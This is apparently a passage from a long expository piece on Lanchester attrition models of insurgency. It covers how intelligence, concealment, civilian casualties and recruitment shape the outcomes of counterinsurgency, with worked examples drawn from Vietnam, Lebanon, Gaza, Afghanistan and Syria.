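In *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021) give a more general formula that reduces to the condition above when both sides can use all their people at once. They also separate two kinds of ignorance that Deitchman's r combines.

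Suppose the regulars know where every guerrilla was at the start but cannot tell which ones they have already hit, so they keep firing at all the original positions. If a regular who could see his target would disable h guerrillas per minute, then r = h/G₀, and the break-even force becomes

R* = G₀√(2g/h)

If the fighters on both sides are equally effective, the regulars need 1.41 times as many people as the guerrillas. Not knowing who is dead therefore hurts them as much as halving their rate of fire would.

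The regulars may also fire at positions that were never occupied. If guerrillas occupy only a share σ of the possible positions, the regulars' fire is σ times as effective, and R* grows by a factor of √(1/σ). In the ambush with two guerrillas, the regulars are in effect firing at 160 positions, of which two are occupied, so σ is 1/80. Two guerrillas in plain view match two regulars. They match 2.8 if the regulars know the positions but not who is dead, and 25 if the regulars know neither. Almost all of the guerrillas' advantage therefore comes from the regulars not knowing where to fire.

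Regulars sometimes gain more from extra troops or greater effectiveness than from better targeting. Atkinson and colleagues consider regulars who know their opponents' original positions and can direct some share of their fire only at opponents still in action. Once that share is above about 3 per cent, adding 1 per cent more troops helps the regulars more than raising the share by one percentage point. Above about 15 per cent, making each soldier 1 per cent more effective also helps more than raising the share by one point. These thresholds do not apply when the opponents have a large hiding place, because blind fire then achieves so little that even a small amount of well-directed fire is valuable.

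A force may also be unable to use all its people at once. In Lebanon in 1982, at Ein-A-Tinna, the terrain forced 30 Israeli tanks into single file, so the six Syrian tanks facing them had to fight only one at a time. In the model, people who cannot yet fight wait safely in reserve and replace those who fall. If only half of an exposed force can fight at first, it needs about 15 per cent more people to break even. If only a third can, and the force quits when it is down to a quarter of its strength, it needs twice as many people as an equally effective enemy, even when it knows all the enemy's original positions.

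Atkinson and colleagues compare the value of getting one more soldier into the fight with that of being willing to lose one more. Getting another soldier into the fight is better if the reserve is larger than the number of survivors at which the force would quit. For example, a column of 100 regulars might have 30 who can fire and 70 waiting. It gains more from getting another soldier into the fight if it would keep fighting until 40 were left, but more from tolerating another loss if it would quit with 90 left.

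The assumption that forces in reserve are safe fits tanks waiting behind a ridge better than soldiers on a road. In a well-laid ambush, soldiers who cannot find a target may be in full view of the guerrillas.

### The battles that were not ambushes

Much of the war in Vietnam did not fit Deitchman's model of guerrilla war. HistoryNet, introducing a book by Warren Wilkins, describes how North Vietnam's leaders kept seeking large battles in 1966 in the hope of a decisive victory. Their troops often attacked prepared American positions. Such attacks accounted for 32 per cent of the fights in the 1969 study and 47 per cent of the reported communist dead.

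In these assaults the Americans were often under cover while the attackers had to cross open ground, which fits Brackney's version of the mixed law with the Americans as the hidden side. About 11 communist soldiers were reported killed for each American, compared with 3.3 when communist forces ambushed a moving unit. The attackers had the initiative but not the advantage of concealment, and they seem to have accepted heavy losses for reasons that an attrition model does not include. The Pentagon's analysts thought the purpose was partly psychological, to inflict American casualties and wear down the will to continue.

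The Tet offensive, which began at the end of January 1968, was far larger than an ambush. American intelligence estimated at the time that 55,744 North Vietnamese army troops were in the South, but by July it had raised its estimate for January to 93,501. The extra troops help explain how the communist side kept up very heavy fighting until late June despite its losses.

The troops came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos, and communist units could retreat into Laos and Cambodia to recover. According to Scales (1990) in *Firepower in Limited War*, insurgents in such wars commonly receive sanctuary, supplies and sometimes weapons as good as their opponents' from a powerful ally. The mixed law cannot represent this help, because it only allows G to fall.

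Reinforcement alone changes the outcome. If each month the regulars disable 5 per cent of the guerrillas and 1,000 new fighters arrive from abroad, the guerrilla force settles at 20,000, where losses equal arrivals. Doubling the regulars' effort reduces it to 10,000, but no constant level of effort brings it to zero while new fighters keep arriving.

The war ended in 1975 with a conventional offensive by the North Vietnamese army, after American troops had left. Deitchman recalled that the breakthrough came at Ban Me Thuot, a highland town that Montagnards, members of the local hill peoples, had helped to defend. The United States had earlier handed the Montagnard units over to South Vietnamese command. Deitchman had warned Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that this would be a disaster because the Montagnards and the ethnic Vietnamese hated each other. By his account, when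 the attack came, the Montagnards saw no reason to defend the South Vietnamese army and dispersed.

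## Intelligence: what happens when the hidden force can be found

In 2006 Israel attacked Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in the villages and small towns of southern Lebanon. The Israelis outnumbered Hezbollah's fighters by nearly ten to one and had far more firepower, but they could not find most of them, and Hezbollah kept firing missiles into northern Israel. The war helped motivate *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2009), which models aimed fire and area fire as the two ends of a scale. Most armies fall somewhere between Deitchman's regulars, who never learn where the guerrillas are, and those of the square law, who always know.

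### The intelligence function

The guerrillas can still see the regulars, so only the second equation changes:

R' = −gG

G' = −rRp(G)

Here p(G), which Kaplan and colleagues call the intelligence function, is the probability that a regular's shot is directed at a guerrilla when G guerrillas remain. The coefficient r is now the rate at which a regular disables guerrillas when every shot he fires is directed at one. It no longer depends on the size of the hiding place, as it did in the mixed law, because p(G) accounts for that.

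Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

rR dR = g × G/p(G) dG

Integrating both sides gives

rR²/2 − gH(G) = constant, where H(G) = ∫₀^G u/p(u) du

The letter u stands for the number of guerrillas left, which runs from 0 to G. The fight is balanced when the constant is zero, so the break-even force is

R* = √(2gH(G)/r)

Regulars who start with more than this win with √(R₀² − R*²) people left, as before. The two older laws are special cases:

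- If the regulars can see everyone, p = 1 and H = G²/2. Then R* = G√(g/r), which is the square law.
- If they fire at random among P people or places, of which G are guerrillas, p = G/P and H = PG. Then R* = √(2gPG/r), which is the mixed law with r/P as its coefficient.

A constant p also leads to the square law. If one in five of the regulars' shots is always aimed at a guerrilla, they do as well as an army that can see every guerrilla but has a fifth of the firepower.

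For the cases in between, Kaplan and colleagues use a straight line:

p(G) = μ + (1 − μ)G/P

Intelligence guides a share μ of the shots to a guerrilla, and the rest go to random places. In their version P is the number of places where an insurgent could be. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, gives the same form with P as the civilian population. The integral is then

H(G) = P/(1 − μ) × [G − μP/(1 − μ) × ln(1 + (1 − μ)G/(μP))]

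### Why a little intelligence matters so much

Suppose 100 guerrillas are hiding in a town of 10,000 people, and a regular with a target in view is twice as effective as a guerrilla, which is the ratio Kaplan and colleagues use in their main example. Then 2g/r = 1, and R* is the square root of H. For any other ratio, the results need multiplying by √(2g/r).

Regulars who fire blindly need 1,000 people to break even. They need about 555 if intelligence guides 1 per cent of their shots, 217 at 10 per cent and 71 at 100 per cent. The first percentage point reduces the force they need by 445 people, more than the reduction of 146 from going from 10 to 100 per cent.

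One reason is that blind fire is so ineffective. At the start, a random shot has a 1 per cent chance of being directed at a guerrilla, so guiding 1 per cent of the shots roughly doubles the regulars' effectiveness. But doubling it throughout the fight would lower the break-even force only to 707. The rest of the reduction comes from the end of the fight. When ten guerrillas are left, a random shot has only a 0.1 per cent chance, while the guided shots are just as effective as before, so the regulars are eleven times as effective as they would be without guided shots.

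In the integral, with 2g/r = 1, u/p(u) is the amount by which R² falls for each guerrilla disabled when u are left. Under blind fire it is 10,000 for every guerrilla. With 1 per cent of shots guided, it is about 5,000 for the first guerrilla, 3,300 when 50 are left, 900 when ten are left and 100 for the last. Guided fire also ends the fight in a finite time, because there is now a limit to how hard the guerrillas are to hit.

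How much a given share of guided shots helps depends on how well the guerrillas were hidden to begin with. The table gives the break-even force against 100 guerrillas:

| People or places among which they hide | No shots guided | 1% guided | 10% guided | All guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 277 | 179 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 555 | 217 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 705 | 224 | 71 |

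In the first row, guiding 1 per cent of the regulars' shots hardly helps, because they already know all the original positions and lack only the knowledge of who has fallen. In the last row, it cuts the force they need to break even by more than nine-tenths. With 1 per cent of shots guided in both places, the break-even force is only about a quarter larger in a city of a million than in a town of 10,000, rather than ten times as large, and it cannot exceed 707 in a city of any size.

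Keeping μ at 1 per cent in a large city may be very hard, and it has to stay at that level for the whole fight. Kaplan and colleagues describe μ as the fraction of insurgents whose locations the soldiers know, but soldiers use up a fixed list of locations as they fight. If an informer names ten of the 100 guerrillas in the town of 10,000 and the army learns nothing more, the regulars can shoot those ten with aimed fire but must then fight the other 90 blindly. That lowers the break-even force from 1,000 to 949. To lower it to 217, the army needs informers and sensors that keep finding the remaining guerrillas.

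### Better information or more firepower

Kress and MacKay asked which of the two an army should buy, as the title of *Bits or shots in combat?* (2014) suggests. They let both sides mix the two kinds of fire:

R' = −gG[ν + (1 − ν)R/R₀]

G' = −rR[μ + (1 − μ)G/G₀]

Here ν is the share of the guerrillas' fire that is guided, and R₀ and G₀ are the initial force sizes. Setting ν = 1 gives what they call the generalised Deitchman model. Setting μ = 0 as well gives the mixed law.

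Solving the equations in the same way as before shows that the sides are balanced when

rR₀²f(μ) = gG₀²f(ν)

where f(x) = (1 − x)/(2[1 + x ln x/(1 − x)]).

The function f rises from one half with no information to 1 with full information. If both sides have equally good information, it cancels, and only numbers and effectiveness matter. If the guerrillas can see everything, the regulars' position is as follows:

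| Share of regulars' fire that is guided | f(μ) | Extra firepower needed to make up for what they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 23% |
| 80% | 0.93 | 7% |
| 100% | 1.00 | None |

Kress concludes that a small increase in kill rate is worth more than the same proportional increase in information, because raising r by 1 per cent improves every shot, while raising μ by 1 per cent of its value improves only the guided ones. How much of each to buy depends on their prices. Suppose cost rises in proportion to the amount bought. If full information would take a quarter of the budget or less, the army should buy all of it. If it would take half the budget, the army does best with a μ of about 37 per cent, which uses just under a fifth of the money and leaves the army 23 per cent stronger than if it had spent everything on firepower.

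These results assume that the regulars know every original position, because the model spreads blind shots over G₀ places rather than P. This case is the first row of the earlier table, where perfect information can at most double the regulars' strength. Atkinson and colleagues found that in this case extra troops soon become more worthwhile than better targeting.

When guerrillas are hidden in a town of 10,000, raising the share of guided shots from zero to 1 per cent is worth as much as multiplying firepower by 3.2. When their positions are known, the same change is worth 4 per cent more firepower. In the town, going from 1 to 2 per cent is worth another 62 per cent. Doubling r still beats doubling μ, but when μ is 1 per cent, doubling it may take only a few more informers. An army should therefore spend on information while the hiding place is large and mostly unknown, and on firepower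 once it knows roughly where everyone is.

Firepower and intelligence can also work against each other. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson ask why states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. They mainly blame the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, because the way modern forces are organised makes it harder to collect information from local people. In the town of 10,000, an army that guides 2 per cent of its shots needs 436 people. If it doubles its firepower but its guided share falls to 0.5 per cent, it needs 475.

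These comparisons need a value for μ, which nobody can observe directly on a battlefield. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, Washburn calls the ability of military operations research to measure the contribution of information "still primitive". Firepower is easier to count, which may be one reason armies buy more of it.

### Which strongholds to attack

In southern Lebanon, the Israelis had to choose which of many villages to attack. Kaplan and colleagues assume that the government knows how many insurgents are in each stronghold, meaning a village or town, but not which buildings they are in. If the government leaves a stronghold alone, or attacks it and loses, the insurgents there cause k civilian casualties, for example with missiles. The government gives military and civilian casualties equal weight and tries to keep their total low.

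Being able to win is then not enough to justify an attack. A winning force loses R₀ − √(R₀² − R*²) soldiers, and this is less than k only if

R₀ > k/2 + R*²/(2k)

when k is no larger than R*. If the break-even force is 100 and the stronghold threatens 50 civilians, an attack by 110 soldiers would win but cost more lives than it saved. The government needs more than 125. If the stronghold threatens only 20, it needs more than 260.

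Once the government has chosen its targets, the rule of dividing troops in proportion to the break-even forces still applies, because the intelligence function changes R* but not the formula for survivors. Better intelligence about one village therefore frees soldiers for the others.

Choosing the targets is the harder problem. Kaplan and colleagues rank the strongholds by k/R*, the civilian casualties prevented per soldier needed to break even. They work down the list and stop where the total saving is greatest. The resulting plan can fall short of the best one, but never by more than the casualties threatened by one stronghold near the stopping point.

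A government usually shouldn't attack as many strongholds as it could defeat. Suppose it has 2,000 soldiers and faces 20 identical strongholds, each of which has a break-even force of 100 and threatens 100 civilians. If it sends 100 soldiers to each, it destroys every stronghold and saves 2,000 civilians, but loses all 2,000 soldiers. If it attacks only 14, with about 143 soldiers each, it saves 1,400 civilians and loses 572 soldiers.

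Kaplan and colleagues based a larger example loosely on the 2006 war. In it, 750 insurgents in two towns and three villages threaten 520 civilians, and the government has 2,000 soldiers.

| Share of shots guided | Places attacked | Casualties prevented | Casualties remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 12 | 508 |
| 5% | 1 | 122 | 398 |
| 30% | 3 | 302 | 218 |
| 50% | 5 | 378 | 142 |
| 65% | 5 | 410 | 110 |
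| 100% | 5 | 448 | 72 |

They call the return on the first 5 per cent astonishing, since it prevents ten times as many casualties. The factor of ten is large mainly because 12 is so small. Total casualties fall by 22 per cent, which is still a lot for so little information. (The article gives the smaller town as the target when no shots are guided. By its own formulas, that attack would cost 451 soldiers to save 200 civilians, and the figure of 12 belongs to an attack on one of the villages.)

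So far the insurgents have stayed where they were. If they can predict the government's plan, their best arrangement depends on how well it can find them. Suppose 100 guerrillas can either stay in one town of 10,000 people or spread evenly over four such towns, and the regulars must send a separate force to each. With 2g/r = 1 again:

| Share of shots guided | Regulars needed if all 100 are in one town | Regulars needed if 25 are in each of four towns |
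|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 555 | 656 |
| 100% | 71 | 71 |

When the regulars have no intelligence, insurgents can double the force needed to defeat them by spreading out. Spreading out gains them nothing when the regulars have perfect intelligence, and Kaplan and colleagues find that the insurgents should then gather in the single place where battle conditions suit them best. In the example with towns and villages, when intelligence guides a fifth of the government's shots, insurgents who plan ahead cut the number of casualties the government can prevent from 249 to 187. This is a worst case because it assumes that the insurgents know the government's plans and capabilities perfectly.

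### Civilians and decoys

In the models so far, a shot that misses the guerrillas has no other effect. Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, add the people or dummies it might hit instead. Regulars come across guerrillas and civilians in proportion to their numbers. They recognise a guerrilla with probability a and mistake a civilian for one with probability b. If C is the number of civilians,

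G' = −rR × aG/(G + C)

C' = −rR × bC/(G + C)

Suppose 100 guerrillas are hidden among 100 civilians, and both sides are equally effective. Without the civilians, 100 regulars would break even. If the regulars shoot at everybody, half their shots are always wasted, and they need 141. If they identify everyone correctly and spare the civilians, they need 173. They need more in this case because all the civilians survive, so the regulars spend a growing share of their time checking harmless people. When civilians far outnumber guerrillas, the break-even force for regulars who never make a mistake is close to √(2gCG/r), which is the mixed law again, even though every shot is aimed at a guerrilla.

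It matters a great deal, then, whether checking takes time. Gaver and Jacobs assume that it takes as long to deal with a civilian as with a guerrilla. They also give an alternative, suggested by R. L. Helmbold, in which checking takes no time and only mistakes waste effort. The probability that a shot is directed at a guerrilla is then

p = aG/(aG + bC)

Suppose a sensor recognises 90 per cent of guerrillas and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians in a town with 100 guerrillas and 9,900 civilians. It flags 90 guerrillas and 495 civilians, so only 15 per cent of the people flagged are guerrillas. With 2g/r = 1, regulars who shoot at everyone flagged need a force of 239 if checking is instant. If each check takes as long as an attack, they need 1,024, and the sensor gives them no advantage over Deitchman's blind fire.

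False alarms do more harm than missed guerrillas. With instant checking, a sensor that never misses a guerrilla lowers the force needed from 239 to 228. One that still misses a tenth of them but makes half as many false alarms lowers it to 178.

The equations also give the number of civilians hit. Whichever assumption about checking holds, dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

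C = C₀(G/G₀)^(b/a)

By the time the regulars have disabled 90 of the 100 guerrillas, they have also hit about 1,190 civilians. The number is this high, even with an error rate of one in twenty, because there are 99 civilians for every guerrilla. Halving the false alarms reduces it to about 610.

Few governments would accept such numbers, and insurgents can exploit this. Kaplan and colleagues add a penalty of c for each insurgent in a stronghold, to represent the nearby civilians an attack would kill. If cG is larger than k, the government will not attack, however many soldiers it has. For example, it will not attack a village whose 100 insurgents threaten 150 civilians elsewhere if it expects to kill two local civilians for each insurgent and values all civilians equally. Even perfect intelligence does not remove this protection. A rocket crew on the roof of an occupied house is easy to see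 but hard to attack without killing the family inside. Civilian deaths can also bring the guerrillas recruits, an effect that Kress and Szechtman (2009) included in their model in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*.

### Finding people and keeping track of them

A guerrilla whom a sensor has found can disappear again. Gaver and Jacobs allow for this in a second model, in which some regulars only search and others only attack. The searchers move guerrillas from a hidden group into a detected one, and guerrillas they lose track of return to the hidden group. The full equations need a computer, but the share of guerrillas being tracked is easy to calculate if casualties are few. If searchers take nine hours on average to find a hidden guerrilla and lose him again after one, they are tracking a tenth of the guerrillas at any time. Doubling the search effort raises this to 18 per cent. With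 the original search effort, the share falls to 5 per cent if the guerrillas learn to escape tracking in half an hour.

The war in Ukraine has made concealment unusually difficult. By 2025 both armies were watching the front day and night with large numbers of small drones, many with thermal cameras, and using other drones to attack much of what they found. Movement near the front became very dangerous, especially for vehicles and large groups. Infantry still hid, often by moving in twos and threes, sheltering in cellars and dugouts, and crossing open ground in fog or rain, when drones fly badly and their cameras work less well. Both sides used dummy equipment, covers that mask body heat, and jammers that cut a drone's radio link, although jamming does not work on drones controlled through an optical fibre.

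In the model's terms, shelter and bad weather make people harder to find, jamming shortens the time a drone can follow them, and dummies raise the number of false alarms. These measures let a few people at a time survive under observation if they move slowly and seldom gather, but they don't hide a large force. Ukraine is also a war between two armies along a front where few civilians remain. Guerrillas in a city have less need to hide from cameras because they can pass as civilians.

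Drones also expose a weakness in treating μ as a measure of how much an army knows. An army that attacks only what its drones have found has a μ of 1, even if it is tracking very few of its enemies. If it can attack everyone it finds, its results depend on how fast it finds people. With S searchers, each finding any given hidden guerrilla at a rate q,

G' = −qSG

This is Brackney's case of a search that takes much longer than the shooting, so only more or better searching helps.

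A force can search better without adding sensors. In a model that Kress describes, a searcher with an imperfect sensor looks for a hidden cell in many possible places, and a combat team raids each place the sensor flags. The best search order depends on how likely each place is to hold the cell, how reliably the sensor would detect it there, and how many resources the raids and false alarms would use, so it may be better not to start with the most likely place. Kress also reports a study which found that counterterrorism agencies should shift effort from collecting intelligence to analysing it, because reports were waiting in a queue.

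## Recruitment and popular support in models of insurgency

An army that is good at finding guerrillas can still fail to end an insurgency if new people keep joining. Some recruits come from abroad, as in Vietnam, but the army's mistakes can lead others to join. In Kress and Szechtman's model, soldiers who don't know where the guerrillas are kill civilians instead, and these deaths drive other people to join the guerrillas.

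### Civilian deaths and new recruits

Their model keeps the intelligence function, in which a share μ of the regulars' shots is guided to a guerrilla and the rest hit somebody at random in a population of P people. It adds reinforcements for the regulars and recruits for the guerrillas:

R' = b − gG

G' = −rR[μ + (1 − μ)G/P] + J(D)

D = rR(1 − μ)(1 − G/P)

Here b is the number of regulars who arrive each month, D is the number of civilians the army kills each month, and J(D) is the number of people who join the guerrillas as a result. Better intelligence both increases the guerrillas' losses and reduces their recruitment, because more of the army's shots hit guerrillas instead of civilians.

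The simplest recruitment rule is that each civilian death brings the same number of recruits. While guerrillas are a small part of the population, the army disables about μ/(1 − μ) of them for each civilian it kills. The insurgency shrinks only if each death brings fewer recruits than that:

| Share of shots guided | Guerrillas disabled per civilian killed | Recruitment that cancels the army's effort |
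|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 recruit per 99 deaths |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 recruit per 9 deaths |
| 33% | 0.5 | 1 recruit per 2 deaths |
| 50% | 1 | 1 recruit per death |
| 80% | 4 | 4 recruits per death |

The number of regulars and their rate of fire have no effect on this threshold. If each death brings too many recruits, sending more soldiers only makes the insurgency grow faster.

Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, apply a similar model, without recruitment, to the war in Gaza. They estimate the guided share at roughly a third, using Palestinian figures for total deaths and Israeli claims about how many of the dead were Hamas fighters. They call these figures highly uncertain and think the true share may be lower. If the share is a third, killing all of Hamas's estimated 30,000 to 40,000 fighters would also kill about twice as many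 civilians, and guiding one more shot in a hundred would reduce civilian deaths by about 4.5 per cent. According to the table above, one recruit for every two civilian deaths would then be enough to replace every fighter killed.

### Stalemate or defeat

With perfect intelligence, the army quickly eliminates the guerrillas and no civilians die. Kress reports that when intelligence is imperfect, under assumptions he considers reasonable, the government can contain the insurgency or lose to it, but can never eradicate it.

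In the first equation, the number of regulars holds steady only if their losses equal their reinforcements, which requires G = b/g. This containment level is the number of guerrillas whose attacks the army can absorb indefinitely, and it may be far higher than the government wants. Neither firepower nor intelligence appears in the formula.

The claim that eradication is impossible depends on the recruitment rule. If recruitment is proportional to deaths and μ stays fixed, an army above the threshold in the table can reduce the guerrillas to zero. If recruitment instead accelerates as deaths rise, the insurgency revives. When few guerrillas are left, the army loses hardly anyone, so reinforcements make it larger and it kills more civilians, until recruitment exceeds the guerrillas' losses. The insurgency also revives if informers have less to report as the guerrillas become scarce, because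 μ then falls below the threshold.

Kress describes two possible stalemates, a fragile one with little government violence and a more stable one with a lot. Some invented figures can produce both. Suppose a region has 100,000 people, 30 per cent of shots are guided, and each regular shoots one person every 50 months. Each guerrilla disables one regular every ten months, and 100 new regulars arrive each month, so a stalemate requires 1,000 guerrillas. Ten people join the guerrillas each month whatever the army does, and D civilian deaths bring another D²/400. With 1,000 guerrillas in the field, the monthly figures are:

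| Regulars | Civilians killed | Guerrillas recruited | Guerrillas disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,900 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| 6,000 | 83 | 27 | 37 |
| 10,900 | 151 | 67 | 67 |
| 15,000 | 208 | 118 | 92 |

Recruitment and losses balance at about 1,900 regulars and at about 10,900. If the smaller army loses a few hundred soldiers, the guerrillas gain more people than they lose and rise above 1,000. The army's losses then exceed its reinforcements, so it shrinks further and is eventually defeated.

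If the larger army loses a few hundred soldiers, it kills fewer civilians, and guerrilla recruitment falls by more than guerrilla losses do. The guerrillas then fall below 1,000, and the army recovers. This stalemate is stable only because extra soldiers raise guerrilla recruitment by more than they raise guerrilla losses. The two forces settle into it very slowly, taking about 25 years with these figures to complete one cycle around it, so a real war would probably end for some other reason first.

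If too many people join the insurgency for reasons other than civilian deaths, neither stalemate exists and the government loses. In this example, the limit is about 20 such recruits a month. It falls to 7 if only 20 per cent of shots are guided and rises to 47 if 40 per cent are.

In 2014, Kress saw the model's prediction of containment confirmed in Afghanistan and Syria. Insurgents have since overthrown both governments, Afghanistan's in 2021 and Syria's in 2024. An insurgent victory is the model's other possible outcome.

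### Why this is a best case for the government

Kress and Szechtman call their model a best-case scenario because its assumptions mostly favour the government. In the model, reinforcements keep arriving however badly the war goes, and voters never tire of it. Civilians angered by a massacre keep giving the army information, so μ stays the same. Guerrillas do not force anyone to join. According to *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, the original model also leaves out people who join for ideological reasons, so the ten monthly recruits in the example above make that example less favourable to the government than the original model.

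However, the model puts the government at a disadvantage by assuming that each soldier keeps shooting at the same rate even when almost no guerrillas are left, at which point nearly every unguided shot kills a civilian. A government that noticed the insurgency fading could send soldiers home or tell them to hold their fire, which might prevent the revival described above.

### Loyalty and control

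Besides joining the fight, civilians pay taxes, hide fighters and pass on information, usually to help whichever side controls the place where they live. Intriligator and Brito (1988), in *A Predator-Prey Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, included this control in their equations by tracking the numbers of guerrillas, soldiers and people under guerrilla control. They borrowed their approach from ecology, where similar equations describe how predator and prey populations affect each other, and studied the possible paths of a war without using real data.

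Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *When do armed revolts succeed*, separate control from loyalty. Everyone supports either the government or the rebels, and everyone lives under one or the other, so some people live under the side they oppose. Let s be the share of the population that supports the government. Let x be the share that supports it and lives under it, and y the share that supports the rebels and lives under them. Then

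x' = f_R x(s − x) − h_G xy

y' = f_G y(1 − s − y) − h_R xy

The government frees its supporters from rebel rule at rate f_R and captures rebel areas at rate h_R. The rebels' corresponding rates are f_G and h_G. Each side fights better among its own supporters, so f_R is larger than h_R and f_G is larger than h_G. Only forces based among their supporters attack, because those in hostile areas are busy policing the residents.

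Every term multiplies an attacking share by a defending share, as in the linear law, so a small force is hard to eliminate.

This form also explains the paper's main result, that the outcome doesn't depend on how large the two sides are at the start. Suppose the rebels have taken almost the whole country and the government holds only a tiny loyal area. Then y is close to 1 − s, and the loyal area grows at a rate of f_R s − h_G(1 − s) per head. If this is positive, the area grows however small it is. The rebels can therefore win only if

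f_R/h_G < (1 − s)/s

By the same reasoning, the government can win only if

f_G/h_R < s/(1 − s)

If neither condition holds, the war ends in a stalemate. Both cannot hold at once, because each side fights better among its own supporters.

A side can avoid defeat by fighting well in areas that support it, but to win it must also fight well in areas that support its opponent. Suppose a government has 40 per cent support and is three times as effective as the rebels in loyal areas, while the rebels are twice as effective as the government in rebel areas. The war settles with the government ruling 36 per cent of the population, a third of whom would prefer the rebels. If the government becomes six times as effective in loyal areas, its share rises to 49 per cent, but it still cannot win unless it reduces the rebels' relative effectiveness in rebel areas from 2 to below two-thirds.

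The same distinction applies to foreign help. If an outside power bombs one side's enemy and takes no losses, that side cannot lose, provided some of the bombing supports operations in friendly areas. It can win only if there is enough bombing in hostile areas. Atkinson and colleagues see this pattern in Libya in 2011, where they put support for the rebels at about 40 per cent. Qaddafi's forces were winning until NATO began to protect rebel areas, which produced a stalemate. The rebels took Tripoli after NATO stepped up its air strikes and supplied them with weapons.

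This agreement is a weak test of the model, because no data set contained the information needed to estimate the rates, and the researchers inferred which side was more effective largely from how the war was going. The other two conflicts they studied had not ended. For Syria, an earlier version of the paper, *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011), forecast that an armed revolt would defeat the Assad government. With support only from the Alawite minority, about 10 per cent of the population, the government would have to be nine times as effective as the rebels in loyal areas to survive. The published version allowed for support of up to 25 per cent, which lowered the requirement to three times, and gave a less confident forecast. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, with extensive Russian and Iranian help.

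The model implied that the Afghan government could prevent a Taliban takeover by looking after the people it already controlled, without pushing the Taliban out of their own areas. In August 2021 the Taliban captured Kabul and nearly every provincial capital in about ten days.

An extension in the same paper fits that collapse better. If people switch their support to whichever side controls more of the country, every stalemate becomes unstable. A side that gains a little ground gains supporters, who help it gain more, until it controls everything. The outcome now depends on the starting position. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) lets civilians stay neutral and withdraw support from a force that grows too large for them to tolerate.

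### Cycles and the shape of the recruitment curve

In Kress and Szechtman's formula, civilian deaths for a given army are highest when there are no guerrillas, which is strange. In *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, published in November 2025, Rouzbeh Aghaieebeiklavasani and Gholam Reza Rokni Lamouki assume that the army harms civilians only where guerrillas are mixed in with them. For a given army, harm to civilians is proportional to (G/P)(1 − G/P), where G/P is the guerrillas' share of the population. This harm is zero when there are no guerrillas and highest when they make up half the population.

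They also question whether more harm always brings more recruits. Recruitment might level off, or it might fall once violence becomes severe enough to separate guerrillas from the people who supply them, or to turn those people against them. Their main example uses the curve

J(C) = 5C²e^(−4C³) + 0.2

where C is a scaled measure of harm. The 0.2 stands for long-standing grievances that bring in recruits even when the army harms nobody. Recruitment rises to nearly five times that level when C is about 0.55, and then falls back towards 0.2.

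This curve can produce three stalemates instead of two. The outer two are unstable. Around the middle one, the forces can go through a repeating cycle in which the guerrillas grow and dominate, then the government recovers and dominates.

If the guerrillas become more effective, the cycle widens until it reaches one of the unstable stalemates and disappears, an event called a homoclinic bifurcation. The war then ends in one side's defeat. In the example the government loses, but with other parameter values greater guerrilla effectiveness can lead to the guerrillas' defeat.

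The conclusions depend heavily on the chosen functions and numbers. Three stalemates exist only when r, the regulars' effectiveness, is between about 2.81 and 2.93. The cycle at r = 2.857 disappears when g rises from 0.950 to about 0.951. Cycles also need a huge insurgency. For one to form around the middle stalemate, guerrillas must make up less than half the population but more than

(√μ − μ)/(1 − μ)

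If half of all shots are guided, as in the paper's example, the guerrillas must exceed 41 per cent of the population, and in the example they make up 42 per cent. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would rule out its own example.) Even if only 1 per cent of shots are guided, the guerrillas must exceed 9 per cent.

The cycles come from the new formula for harm. With Kress and Szechtman's formula, cycles are impossible as long as extra deaths never reduce recruitment. The suggestion that extreme violence can help a government win comes directly from the falling part of the curve, which Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki base on accounts of wars such as those in Guatemala and El Salvador rather than on a fit to data.

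### Do civilian deaths strengthen insurgents?

Researchers have tested the link between civilian deaths and later violence in several wars. For Iraq, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used records of where and when violence happened between 2004 and 2009 to compare weekly changes within districts. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Shapiro (2014) concludes in a summary, *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, that people blamed both sides.

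The effect in Iraq lasted less than four weeks. That seems too short for recruitment, and Condra and Shapiro suggest that civilians were giving or withholding information. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* supports this with records of tips, which became less frequent after Coalition forces killed civilians and more frequent after insurgents did. In the equations, civilian deaths caused by the army lower μ rather than raise J(D). This can still do large damage, because if the guided share drops from a third to a quarter, one recruit for every three civilian deaths is enough to cancel the army's effort, instead of one for every two.

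Results from Afghanistan are closer to what Kress and Szechtman assumed. PRI's *Afghanistan avoid civilian deaths both strategic and moral imperative* (2013) describes a study of 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, in which each incident that harmed civilians led to an average of six more clashes. The researchers, who included Condra and Shapiro, compared districts with similar earlier trends in violence. They took the increase, which built up over weeks, as a sign of revenge rather than lost information, and they found no similar slow increase in Iraq. But more clashes do not necessarily mean more recruits, since the same fighters may have attacked more often.

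A survey by Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai in 204 Afghan villages measured support instead of attacks. Harm by foreign forces increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the foreign forces. This could make recruitment harder to reverse than the Iraqi results suggest.

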